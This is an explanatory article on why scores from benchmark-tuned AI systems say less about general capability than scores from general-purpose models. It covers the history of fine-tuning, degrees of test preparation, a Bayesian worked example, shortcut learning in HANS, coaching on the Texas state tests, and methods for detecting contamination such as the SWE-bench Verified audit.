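# Benchmark-Tuned Systems and General-Purpose Models: Why Task-Specific Tuning Is Excluded When Judging General Capability

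## What is the difference between a general-purpose model and one tuned on a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AI researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress. A model may score high because it is broadly able and would do about as well on another test of the same skill, or because its developers prepared it for this particular test. People judging general capability, meaning ability across many different tasks, often exclude scores from models prepared for the test.

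A general-purpose model here means one that developers train on broad data, offer for many kinds of task, and do not specially prepare for the test in question. A task-tuned system is a model, or a model plus the software around it, that someone has prepared for one benchmark or its type of task. Both definitions depend on the test, so the same model can count as general-purpose on a law exam and task-tuned on a set of grid puzzles if its developers trained it specifically on such puzzles.

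### How developers train models and how testers score them

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe an early and influential example at Google. They took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, selected 15% of the word pieces, masked most of those, and trained the network to recover the originals.

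Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually with correct answers attached, and adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to fit them. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the weights, but it uses grades instead of correct answers. The model attempts a task, a person or a program grades the attempt, and the training makes well-graded behaviour more likely. Developers call all training after pretraining "post-training".

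Many benchmarks have a training split, which contains examples with answers that developers may train a model on, and a test split, which contains the items used for scoring. If the operator keeps the test items from developers so that nobody can train on them, those items are a held-out set.

In few-shot prompting, the tester puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question, and the model picks up the pattern from them without any change to its weights. Zero-shot prompting works the same way, but with an instruction and no examples. A harness is the software around a model during a test: the prompts, the memory, the tools, and the loop that calls the model repeatedly.

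### From fine-tuning to few-shot testing

Between about 2018 and 2020, developers normally fine-tuned a model on a benchmark's own training split before testing it. The leading benchmark was *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a set of nine English tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. Each task had a training split, ranging from 634 to roughly 393,000 examples. The stated aim was general language understanding, and Wang and colleagues included tasks with little training data so that a successful model would have to use knowledge learned elsewhere. But they put almost no limits on how a system worked, and they acknowledged that a developer could enter nine unrelated models, one for each task, though they expected such an entry to lose.

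Devlin and colleagues built BERT, a strong entry on the GLUE benchmark, by pretraining one network and then fine-tuning a separate copy for each task, with three passes over that task's training data. The pretrained network was general, but each task's score came from a copy tuned for that task alone. The tuning took at most an hour on a single Google AI processor for any result in the paper. BERT reached a GLUE score of 80.5, against 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT model.

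By July 2019 the best GLUE score, 88.4, had passed an estimate of human performance, 87.1. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced eight harder tasks but still let entrants tune their systems on each one. They accepted only tasks that already had public training data, and their own baseline again used a separate copy of BERT for each task. Entrants could use nearly any other data, public or private, except the test data. They could submit only twice a day and six times a month, to stop them from fitting their systems to the hidden answers by trial and error. Meanwhile, as *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) recounts, the field had come to treat this family of tests as a general marker of progress. So for a couple of years the field measured general ability by scores that came from task-specific tuning, which the rules fully allowed.

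GPT-3 changed the practice of fine-tuning a model for each task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) calls fine-tuning "the most common approach in recent years", but it reports tests of a single OpenAI model, with 175 billion weights, on more than two dozen datasets without any updates to those weights. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples of each task in the prompt. The large version of BERT, fine-tuned on the benchmark's 125,000 training examples, scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. On one of the eight tasks, deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance. Although few-shot prompting was less accurate than the best fine-tuning, it was attractive because a single unchanged model could attempt every task and nobody had to collect thousands of labelled examples first.

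Benchmark designers soon built this into their tests. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. It has 14,079 test questions, 1,540 for adjusting settings, and five per subject to put in the prompt. It has no training split like GLUE's. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure what models had learned in pretraining, so they scored them "exclusively in zero-shot and few-shot settings".

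Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) write in *Leaderboard Incentives* that benchmarks used to come with a fixed training set, whereas benchmarks for large language models typically supply only test data and let developers choose their own training data. Developers can still prepare for these benchmarks, but they no longer have an approved way to do so. Outsiders also know less about how they prepared, since under GLUE an entrant had probably trained on the supplied data. Some benchmarks still include training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a puzzle benchmark called ARC-AGI-2, lists 400 public training tasks alongside semi-private and private test sets, and the benchmark's operators report top scores only on the two test sets.

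### Degrees of preparation

There are several cases between a model trained on a benchmark's answers and one that never saw anything like the benchmark. To illustrate them, suppose a university publishes 1,200 school-level maths word problems, each with a whole number as its answer. It offers 200 of them, with solutions, as a training split and uses the other 1,000 as the test. The table orders the cases roughly from the most direct contact with the test to the least. The harness is an exception because it can be combined with any of the others.

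| Preparation | What it looks like on the maths benchmark | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test items | The developer gets hold of the 1,000 test problems and trains on them | Cheating if deliberate; an accident spoils the score just the same |
| Training on the official training split | The developer fine-tunes on the 200 public problems | Legitimate where the rules allow it |
| Training on synthetic lookalikes | A program writes 50,000 new problems on the pattern of the public ones | Disputed |
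| Training on data in the test's format | The developer rewrites ordinary maths text as short problems with whole-number answers | Legitimate as training; disputed as a basis for comparing models |
| Choosing training data by benchmark results | The developer tries several mixtures of text and keeps the one that scores best on the benchmark | Legitimate for broad sets of tests; disputed when one test decides |
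| A harness with task strategies | The weights stay as they were, but the prompt tells the model to list the quantities, write an equation and reject fractions | Disputed |
| No known preparation | The developer released the model before the university wrote the problems | Legitimate |

"Legitimate" here means only that the developer did nothing wrong. BERT's GLUE entries broke no rule, and they were task-tuned systems all the same.

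Test items can get into training data by accident. Brown and colleagues tried to filter the test sets of all their benchmarks out of GPT-3's training text, but a bug let some overlaps through, and retraining would have cost too much. They measured how the overlaps affected the results, and marked suspect results with an asterisk or withheld them. Accidental contamination and the methods for finding it raise further problems, but researchers agree that test data should not be in the training set.

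Sources differ on how to treat training on imitations of a benchmark's tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of game-like environments from the ARC Prize Foundation. It classes an agent trained on many synthetic imitations of those environments as a case of "domain-specific overfitting", which the official leaderboard tries to discount. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses "training on the test task" for any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation tasks into training. That definition would cover training on imitations, and the paper says explicitly that training on the test task is not malpractice. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns what a leaderboard for general intelligence should count and the second concerns whether a developer has misbehaved.

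A developer who makes new training tasks can check them for copies of test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared wording, near-duplicates and similar meaning. A clean result would rule out borrowed questions, but it could not show that the training tasks differed in kind from the test, which is what the argument over lookalike tasks is about.

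Training on the test's format is subtler, because the content may have nothing to do with the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point to StableLM 2, whose developers recast some pretraining data to look more like question answering, and to Qwen and Olmo 1.7, whose developers mixed instructions and responses into pretraining. An early hint that such training can raise scores came when Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU. They tested UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion weights that had been fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, without tuning it further. It scored 48.9%, while GPT-3, some sixteen times larger, scored 43.9% with examples in the prompt. Practice with the format plausibly explains part of the gap, though the two models differ in other respects too.

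Developers also use benchmarks to choose training text. To plan BLOOM, an open multilingual model, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, trained small models on three text collections and compared their average accuracy over 27 benchmark tasks. The Pile, a mixture of web pages with academic text, code and other curated sources, scored 42.79%, the web collection C4 scored 42.77%, and another web collection, OSCAR, scored 41.72%. Benchmarks can influence the choice of training data in this way even if no test items enter it. Comparing collections on 27 varied tasks looks like ordinary quality control, but many rounds of comparison on a single benchmark would be hard to distinguish from tuning. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining mixtures through extensive trials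 of this type.

A harness can be tuned to a benchmark while the model inside it stays unchanged. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a 2024 system for an earlier set of ARC puzzles, in which the model writes small Python programs to transform the puzzle. The harness scores each program on training examples and sends the best ones back for revision, over successive generations. With Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5, the system solved 53.6% of the puzzles at about $29 each. Anyone could have rented the same model, so the system's distinctive part was the procedure around it. *ARC-AGI-3* puts harnesses with benchmark-specific strategies in the same class as training on lookalike tasks, because the scores then reflect the designer's intelligence as well as the machine's. The distinction is a matter of degree, since every test needs some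 prompt and even a plain one tells the model something about the task. People disagree about how much of the solution a human may write in advance.

The last row of the table says "no known preparation" because an outsider usually can't establish that there was none. Brown and colleagues came close by inventing tasks, such as unscrambling the letters of a word or using a new word in a sentence after seeing its definition once, but they claimed only that such tasks were unlikely to have appeared in exactly that form in training. For most recent models the pretraining data is not public, so an outsider has to rely on the developer's word or check whether the test was published after the training data's cutoff date.

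### Why "fine-tuned" does not settle the matter

Whether a model has been fine-tuned does not determine whether it is general-purpose. The chat models behind everyday AI assistants have been through a good deal of fine-tuning, and often reinforcement learning as well, but they remain general-purpose because the aim was to make them follow all sorts of instructions from all sorts of people. Fine-tuning on many tasks at once can even widen the range of tasks a model can do. Le Scao and colleagues note that it can give excellent results on tasks for which the prompt contains no examples. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* draws the line in about the right place when it separates "benchmark-specific" training from "general-purpose" post-training and rules out only the former in its own experiments.

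Conversely, a model labeled "pretrained" can still have had plenty of practice on instruction data. Hugging Face, a model-sharing company, separated base models from chat models on its leaderboard to make comparisons fair. Qwen and Olmo 1.7 would count as base models under that rule, even though their pretraining included instruction data.

The difference depends on how broad the added data was and whether the developer chose it with a particular test in mind. Readers can check the breadth if the developer publishes the data, but the purpose is harder to check. Suppose two companies start with the same model and tune it for chat on the same million conversations and the same 20,000 maths word problems. One adds the problems because schoolchildren keep asking for help with homework, and the other because it wants a higher score on the maths benchmark. The two models will be the same, apart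 from the chance variation of any training run.

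## Why does a tuned score say less about general capability?

The two companies' models would get the same score on the maths benchmark, and it would be equally good evidence of mathematical ability for both. So the argument for excluding tuned systems has to rest on how preparation affects the inferences people draw from a score, not on what the developer intended. Intention is still a useful clue, because a developer who wants a higher score will tend to choose training data that raises it, whether or not the data improves anything else.

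### From a sample to an ability

The argument has four steps:

1. A benchmark is a sample. Its items stand in for a much larger set of tasks that call on the same ability, most of which nobody will ever test.
2. Reasoning from the sample to the ability assumes that the system finds the sampled tasks about as hard as the rest. In practice, this means that nobody prepared it for the sample in particular.
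3. Tuning for the benchmark makes the sampled tasks easier for the system without necessarily making the others easier.
4. A tuned system's score is therefore good evidence that it can do the benchmark's tasks, and much weaker evidence that it has the wider ability.

An election poll depends on the same assumption. A thousand voters can represent millions, but not if one party has found out who they are and canvassed each of them at home.

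How much tuning undermines a score depends on how broad a conclusion is drawn from it. If a model was trained on the university's exact 1,000 maths problems, its score is not good evidence even that it can solve other school-level word problems. A model tuned on 50,000 similar problems may well be good at such word problems, including ones it has never seen, and a held-out test set would confirm this. But it would be a mistake to take its score as a sign that it can also do geometry or check a proof, because the tuning gave it practice only at word problems.

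Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities, treats this as a question of construct validity. An ability such as reasoning is a construct, something psychologists cannot observe directly but posit to explain patterns in test results. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct rather than, for example, familiarity with the question format. The best-known such construct is the g factor, or general intelligence, which Charles Spearman proposed in the early twentieth century after noticing that people who did well on one kind of intelligence test tended to do well on seemingly unrelated ones. General capability in AI is a construct too. Validity also depends on who takes the test and under what conditions, so the same benchmark can measure general capability well in untuned models and poorly in tuned ones.

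Intelligence tests depend on their tasks being new to the person taking them. Chollet (2019) notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that psychologists assume people do not practise for these tests, an assumption that is hard to enforce for machines. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogy puzzles like those in intelligence tests. In Chollet's view, the program only recorded a solution that its programmer had worked out.

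### A worked example

The third step is only that tuning does not *necessarily* help on other tasks, so how strongly a tuned score is evidence of general capability depends on the numbers. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a tester picks one AI system at random from 1,000, of which 200 are general and 800 are narrow. Before any test, the tester should be 20% confident that the system is general. A general system has a 90% chance of passing the benchmark. A narrow system has a 10% chance if it hasn't been tuned for the benchmark and an 80% chance if it has.

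If the tester can rule out tuning, 180 of the general systems and 80 of the narrow ones pass, so a system that passes has a probability of 180/260, or about 69%, of being general. If developers had tuned every narrow system, 640 of them would pass, and the probability would be 180/820, or about 22%. The table adds two cases in between.

| Share of narrow systems that developers tuned | Narrow systems that pass, out of 800 | Probability that a passing system is general |
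|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 69% |
| One in ten | 136 | 57% |
| Half | 360 | 33% |
| All | 640 | 22% |

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds that a system is general after it passes the test equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of the two pass rates. The odds start at 1 to 4. Without tuning, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises the odds to 9 to 4. With tuning, the ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which raises them only to 1.125 to 4, or a probability of 22%. General systems may also gain from tuning, but even if they always passed, that probability would rise only to 24%.

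When a system that may have been tuned passes the test, belief in its generality still rises slightly, from 20% to 22%. This is a reason to set the score aside, not to conclude that the system is narrow. The system may be as general as any other, and the tester has to find out in some other way.

The result also depends heavily on how well tuning works. If tuning raised a narrow system's chance of passing only from 0.1 to 0.2, a pass would still raise the probability that a system is general to 53%, even if every narrow system were tuned. Benchmarks that reward preparation therefore need a rule against it, though some preparation is acceptable when it helps little.

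### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet's paper gives reasons to think that tuning often works well on narrow systems. Chollet, then at Google and later a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, distinguishes skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he defines intelligence as that efficiency. By this definition, if two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they did not know about in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. A fair measure therefore has to control for "priors" (what the system knows at the start, including whatever its developers built in) and "experience" (its practice or training data). It must also account for how much the test differs from anything the system or its developers have encountered.

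In his formal version, an "intelligent system" trains on a task by receiving situations and feedback, and produces a "skill program". The skill program is then frozen and evaluated without the intelligent system's help. In one of his examples, the intelligent system is a procedure that trains neural networks to play games, and the skill program is the finished network for one game. An ordinary benchmark score measures the skill program, whereas intelligence is a property of the process that produced it. For a task-tuned system, much of that process was the developers' own thinking.

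Chollet argues that developers can give a system skill through prior knowledge or training data. His extreme example is little more than a lookup table. It stores situations with the right response to each, and answers a new situation by finding the closest stored one. With unlimited training data, such a table could master any video game and still be useless at everything else. A less extreme example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

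Machine-learning researchers usually guard against this by testing a system on items it has not seen. Chollet calls success on such items system-centric generalization. He contrasts it with developer-aware generalization, which in effect counts the developer as part of the system and requires handling situations that neither has encountered before. A model tuned on synthetic lookalikes has not seen the test items, but its developer knew what kind of task was coming and planned for it. Adding more tasks to a benchmark does not solve the problem if developers know all of them in advance, which is Chollet's complaint about GLUE and SuperGLUE. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the same reasoning to keep specially prepared systems off the official leaderboard for *ARC-AGI-3*.

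Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this efficiency, though it grants that the efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which put Chollet's definition into practice, may instead measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. The case for excluding tuned systems needs only his more modest claim that preparation can increase skill without increasing generality, which neither criticism disputes.

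Strict control for experience would also disqualify general-purpose models. Chollet lists knowledge from pretraining among the things that make GLUE easy to game, and a model trained on a large part of the web has surely seen some material relevant to any given test. Excluding tuned systems removes only the most deliberate use of experience to raise a score. An out-of-the-box score is therefore better evidence of general capability than a tuned one, but it still doesn't control for experience as Chollet asked.

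### High marks from a shortcut

A tuned model can earn a high score on held-out items, within the rules, without having the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) shows how this can happen, using an experiment from the fine-tuning era on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The standard dataset, MNLI, has 392,702 training examples. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on it were learning to answer that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. In MNLI, 2,158 training examples support this crude rule and 261 contradict it. The rule fails on pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it.

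They built a test set called HANS around three versions of this shortcut, using templates to generate 30,000 sentence pairs. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. They then fine-tuned BERT and trained three older types of model on MNLI, and tested all four on HANS.

BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut works, it scored 95% to 99%. On the pairs where the shortcut fails, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for the three versions of the shortcut, when guessing would have given 50%. BERT got none right when the second sentence swapped subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". The other models mostly did worse. Three linguists who knew nothing about the project averaged 97% on a selection of the pairs. Paid online workers averaged 76%, so the sentences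 are tricky, but they did about equally well on both kinds of pair, which suggests that people do not fall for the shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new HANS-style examples to the MNLI training data and trained the models again. BERT now scored 100% on every part of HANS, while its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. Nobody could have told from those two MNLI scores that the original BERT got nearly all of HANS's trick examples wrong and the retrained one got them all right.

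The models in this study are far weaker than current ones, and the result doesn't indicate how often today's models take shortcuts. The experiment also had no untuned model for comparison. But it shows that a held-out test set of the same type as the training data can fail to reveal a large gap between score and ability.

### Coaching in human tests

Psychologists have met the same problem in people. A "g-loaded" test is one whose results correlate strongly with the g factor, so across a population it is a good guide to general intelligence. *Score gains on g-loaded tests: No g* (2007), an article in the journal *Intelligence*, concludes that when scores on such tests go up, general intelligence does not go up with them.

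An analogy that Chollet uses for another purpose helps explain this. Suppose a large group of people run 100 metres, swim, do sit-ups and throw basketballs. Their results will correlate because fitter people tend to do better at everything, so throwing basketballs will be a reasonable indicator of fitness. Someone who then spends a month practising only throws will get better at throwing but will hardly run any faster.

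The best-documented case in schooling comes from Texas. In the 1990s the state tested its pupils every year with the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills. Graduation and, in some cases, teachers' pay depended on the results. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared the gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test whose results had no such consequences. Outsiders administer the national test, and it can cover more material because each pupil answers only a sample of its questions. To put both tests on one scale, Klein and colleagues divided each gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread.

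Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose on the national test by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about the same as in the rest of the country. On the state test, the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. The gap between white and Black pupils shrank on the state test but grew slightly on the national one. In fourth-grade maths, Texas improved by 0.25 to 0.43 on the national test between 1992 and 1996, well ahead of the country as a whole, but its gains on the state test were much larger.

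Klein and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they considered narrow test preparation plausible. Texas published the questions each year, the next year's questions looked very similar, and teachers reported spending a lot of class time on practice. If pupils try less hard on a test that does not count, this should not distort the trend, because it should be true every year.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders at 20 schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between a school's average on the state maths test and its average on another maths test was 0.02. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, and the researchers were reluctant to generalise from them.

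Another team at the same research organisation, RAND, had recently praised Texas for its progress, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* presented the two studies as directly conflicting. But both teams used the national test to judge how Texas pupils were doing, and they disagreed over how impressive those results were. The more favourable study therefore does not show that the larger gains on the state test were real.

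### Objections

Chollet argues that a high score is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a machine, even though people also prepare for exams. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn, which would have served for many other things. People also have limited time to practise and share much the same innate equipment, which keeps their scores roughly comparable. Developers can give a machine far more practice, or write the solution in by hand. Human scores can lose credibility too, as the Texas scores did, for much the same reason as a tuned benchmark score. But preparation does not in itself disqualify a score. Scores would be easier to compare if every candidate had the same preparation, so some researchers propose tuning every model equally.

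Another objection is that tuning can transfer. A model trained on one task may improve at others, and excluding tuning would then ignore real progress. HANS offers some support for this. McCoy and colleagues took the BERT model trained on HANS-style examples and tested it on someone else's dataset, which used comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog") and a different vocabulary. On the pairs where the shortcut fails, its accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

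Training on some types of sentence could also make a model worse on others. In one run, McCoy and colleagues kept training pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from a passive first sentence, but left out pairs in which it does, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". BERT's score on the omitted type fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

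So transfer happens, but its extent is hard to predict, and a score on the tuned benchmark can't show it. BERT would have scored 100% on HANS whether or not its new skill carried over to other datasets. The evidence of transfer came from a dataset that nobody had tuned it for. In the worked example, tuning that makes systems more general would raise the starting figure of 20%, but a tester would need results from other tests to know that it had. Those results could support the claim of generality without the tuned score, but somebody has to build a test that developers have not yet prepared for.

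A narrow skill may be all that a user needs. An insurer that wants software to sort claims has no reason to care whether it can also write poetry, and a tuned system may be the cheapest option. Chollet calls task-specific performance a perfectly appropriate measure when the task, exactly as specified, is the goal. The argument for excluding tuned systems applies only when judging general capability.

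But even the insurer should check that the benchmark matches the job. Chollet says that the winning models on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, are often too specialised for the competition's data to be used on the real-world version of the same problem. The insurer would learn more from trying the software on a few hundred of its own recent claims than from the benchmark score.

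## How is contamination different from task tuning, and how is either detected?

The insurer's recent claims make a good test partly because no developer can have trained on them. Developers may have trained on most public benchmarks, because the questions are on websites that they copy for training data. Contamination means that test items or their answers reach the model, either in training or during the test, whereas task tuning can be done without showing the model either. Both can raise a score, but they leave different evidence, and a rule that prevents one may not prevent the other.

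### Four kinds of exposure

The table illustrates four cases with the university's maths benchmark. Each can happen by accident, and only the third leaves the test items completely unseen.

| What reaches the model | How it could happen by accident | Does the model see the test items? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test items in training data | A web crawl picks up a page listing the 1,000 test problems | Yes |
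| Reworded items in training data | A tutoring site changes the names and prices in a test problem, and the crawl picks it up | In substance, though not word for word |
| Examples of the same task in training data | The crawl picks up other school-level word problems | No |
| Answers found during the test | The model searches the web for help and finds the answer sheet | Yes, but only during the test |

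Careful developers can miss exact copies of benchmark questions in their training data. The makers of Olmo 3, a model with public training data, filtered it for such questions. But Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in one of the training datasets. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

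Copies of a benchmark can also substitute for a larger amount of ordinary training data. In an experiment reported in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small Qwen model trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks. Without the copies, it averaged 42.5% when trained on 15,000 ordinary examples and 61.2% when trained on 1.2 million.

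Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data can also lead a model to the answer, even after a developer has deleted every exact copy.

In the third case, which Li and Flanigan (2024) named "task contamination" in *Task Contamination*, the pretraining data contains examples of the task. They objected that a model trained on such examples is not really performing the task zero-shot or few-shot, whatever the prompt contains. Despite its name, task contamination is a form of training on the test task.

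A model that can use the web may find the benchmark itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels. At the first, the search results point to pages about the benchmark. At the second, the model opens the article the question was based on. At the third, it finds the question together with its answer. The model can copy the answer only at the third level, but with the source article it can already skip most of the work of finding the answer.

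### Searching the training data

Developers usually check for contamination by cutting each test item into short runs of text and searching the training data for the same runs. They then remove any documents that match. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

This method misses most reworded duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tested several developers' filters on pairs of test and training items they had already identified as duplicates. On problems from CodeForces, a programming-competition site, the best filter caught 6.5% of the pairs, and all the filters together caught 10.9%. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, all the filters together caught 0.6%.

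To find the duplicates, the researchers used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared every test item with all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, took candidates from the closest 0.1% of matches, and had a language model judge whether each was a duplicate. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems.

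These figures need careful interpretation. With hundreds of candidates for each test item, a judge that wrongly flagged a few per cent of them would find a "duplicate" for almost every item, so the researchers had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs. Some MBPP exercises, such as writing a function that flattens a nested list, are also so basic that any large collection of code will contain them. A programmer who has written such a function before has not cheated on the exercise, but it no longer shows whether they can handle something new.

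A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's makers put in their files. Developers can search for the code and drop every file that contains it. If a finished model can write out the code, the model probably trained on a page that included it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends strict filtering by canary strings. But somebody who copies a question into a forum post will probably leave out the code, so the filter will miss the post. A page can also quote the code without containing any questions.

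### What a model can recite

Outsiders usually cannot search a company's training data, but they can test what the finished model has memorized. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a simple test for base models, which continue whatever text they are given. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer so that it would produce more questions in the same style. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt.

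Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, along with the reference solutions. In one case it reproduced the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9.1%. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last among four models. The adjusted score is not an estimate of ability, because ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them.

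The method can produce false alarms. It flagged 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande as leaked in each of the four models, because the benchmark pairs sentences that differ by one word and a model shown one can often work out the other. Missed contamination is harder to rule out, since, as Li and Flanigan stress, failure to extract an item does not show that the model never saw it.

In coding agents, a sign of contamination may be output that includes a rule the model was never given. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 requires a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify the range of each voice. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges used in the hidden tests. This example is weaker than the copied misspelling, because a model could guess such ranges from general knowledge of choral music. But during normal attempts, an automatic judge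 found hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real bug reports from 12 public Python projects. The model gets a report and the unrepaired code, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. Because the projects are public, the original fixes are public too.

OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's researchers first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that they considered almost impossible. One task involved the software Django, and its tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

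The researchers then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 could see the original fix and vary its approach over 15 turns. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID.

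This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. It does not show how many they had seen, or how much lower their scores would be if they had not seen any. A model might also have learned a fix from the project's own code without seeing a copy of the benchmark, but its score would still be suspect.

The audit separately found that many of the tests were faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. That share applies only to these difficult tasks. It equals about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, though the unaudited tasks may include more faulty ones. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific details, such as a function name, that the description didn't mention. In 18.8%, they checked for features missing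 from the description.

Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two also interact. When a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a model will usually fail unless it has memorized the original fix. The more such tasks a benchmark has, the more its top scores depend on memorization.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

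### Scores before and after a cutoff

A model cannot have trained on questions written after its training data was collected. Li and Flanigan therefore used 16 classification datasets to compare how 12 models, including the GPT-3 series and LLaMA, did on datasets released before and after developers collected each model's training data. They checked whether each model beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. There were 136 pairings of a model with an older dataset and 56 with a newer one. The models beat the baseline significantly more often on the older datasets.

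Li and Flanigan found no relation between a dataset's release year and the accuracy of fine-tuned models on it, which suggests that newer datasets are not harder. They also found that one update to GPT-3 raised its scores on datasets from before 2021 and lowered them on later ones, which a general improvement would not explain. These models are years out of date, so the results are not evidence of how well current models handle new tasks.

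A performance gap between old and new datasets also doesn't show whether the model saw the test items themselves or only other examples of the task. Even a dataset released after a model's training cutoff may be contaminated. Later GPT-3 models did surprisingly well on one such dataset, FOMC. Li and Flanigan suspect that its creators tested it on GPT-3 before publishing it and that OpenAI then trained on their inputs.

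### Twin tests

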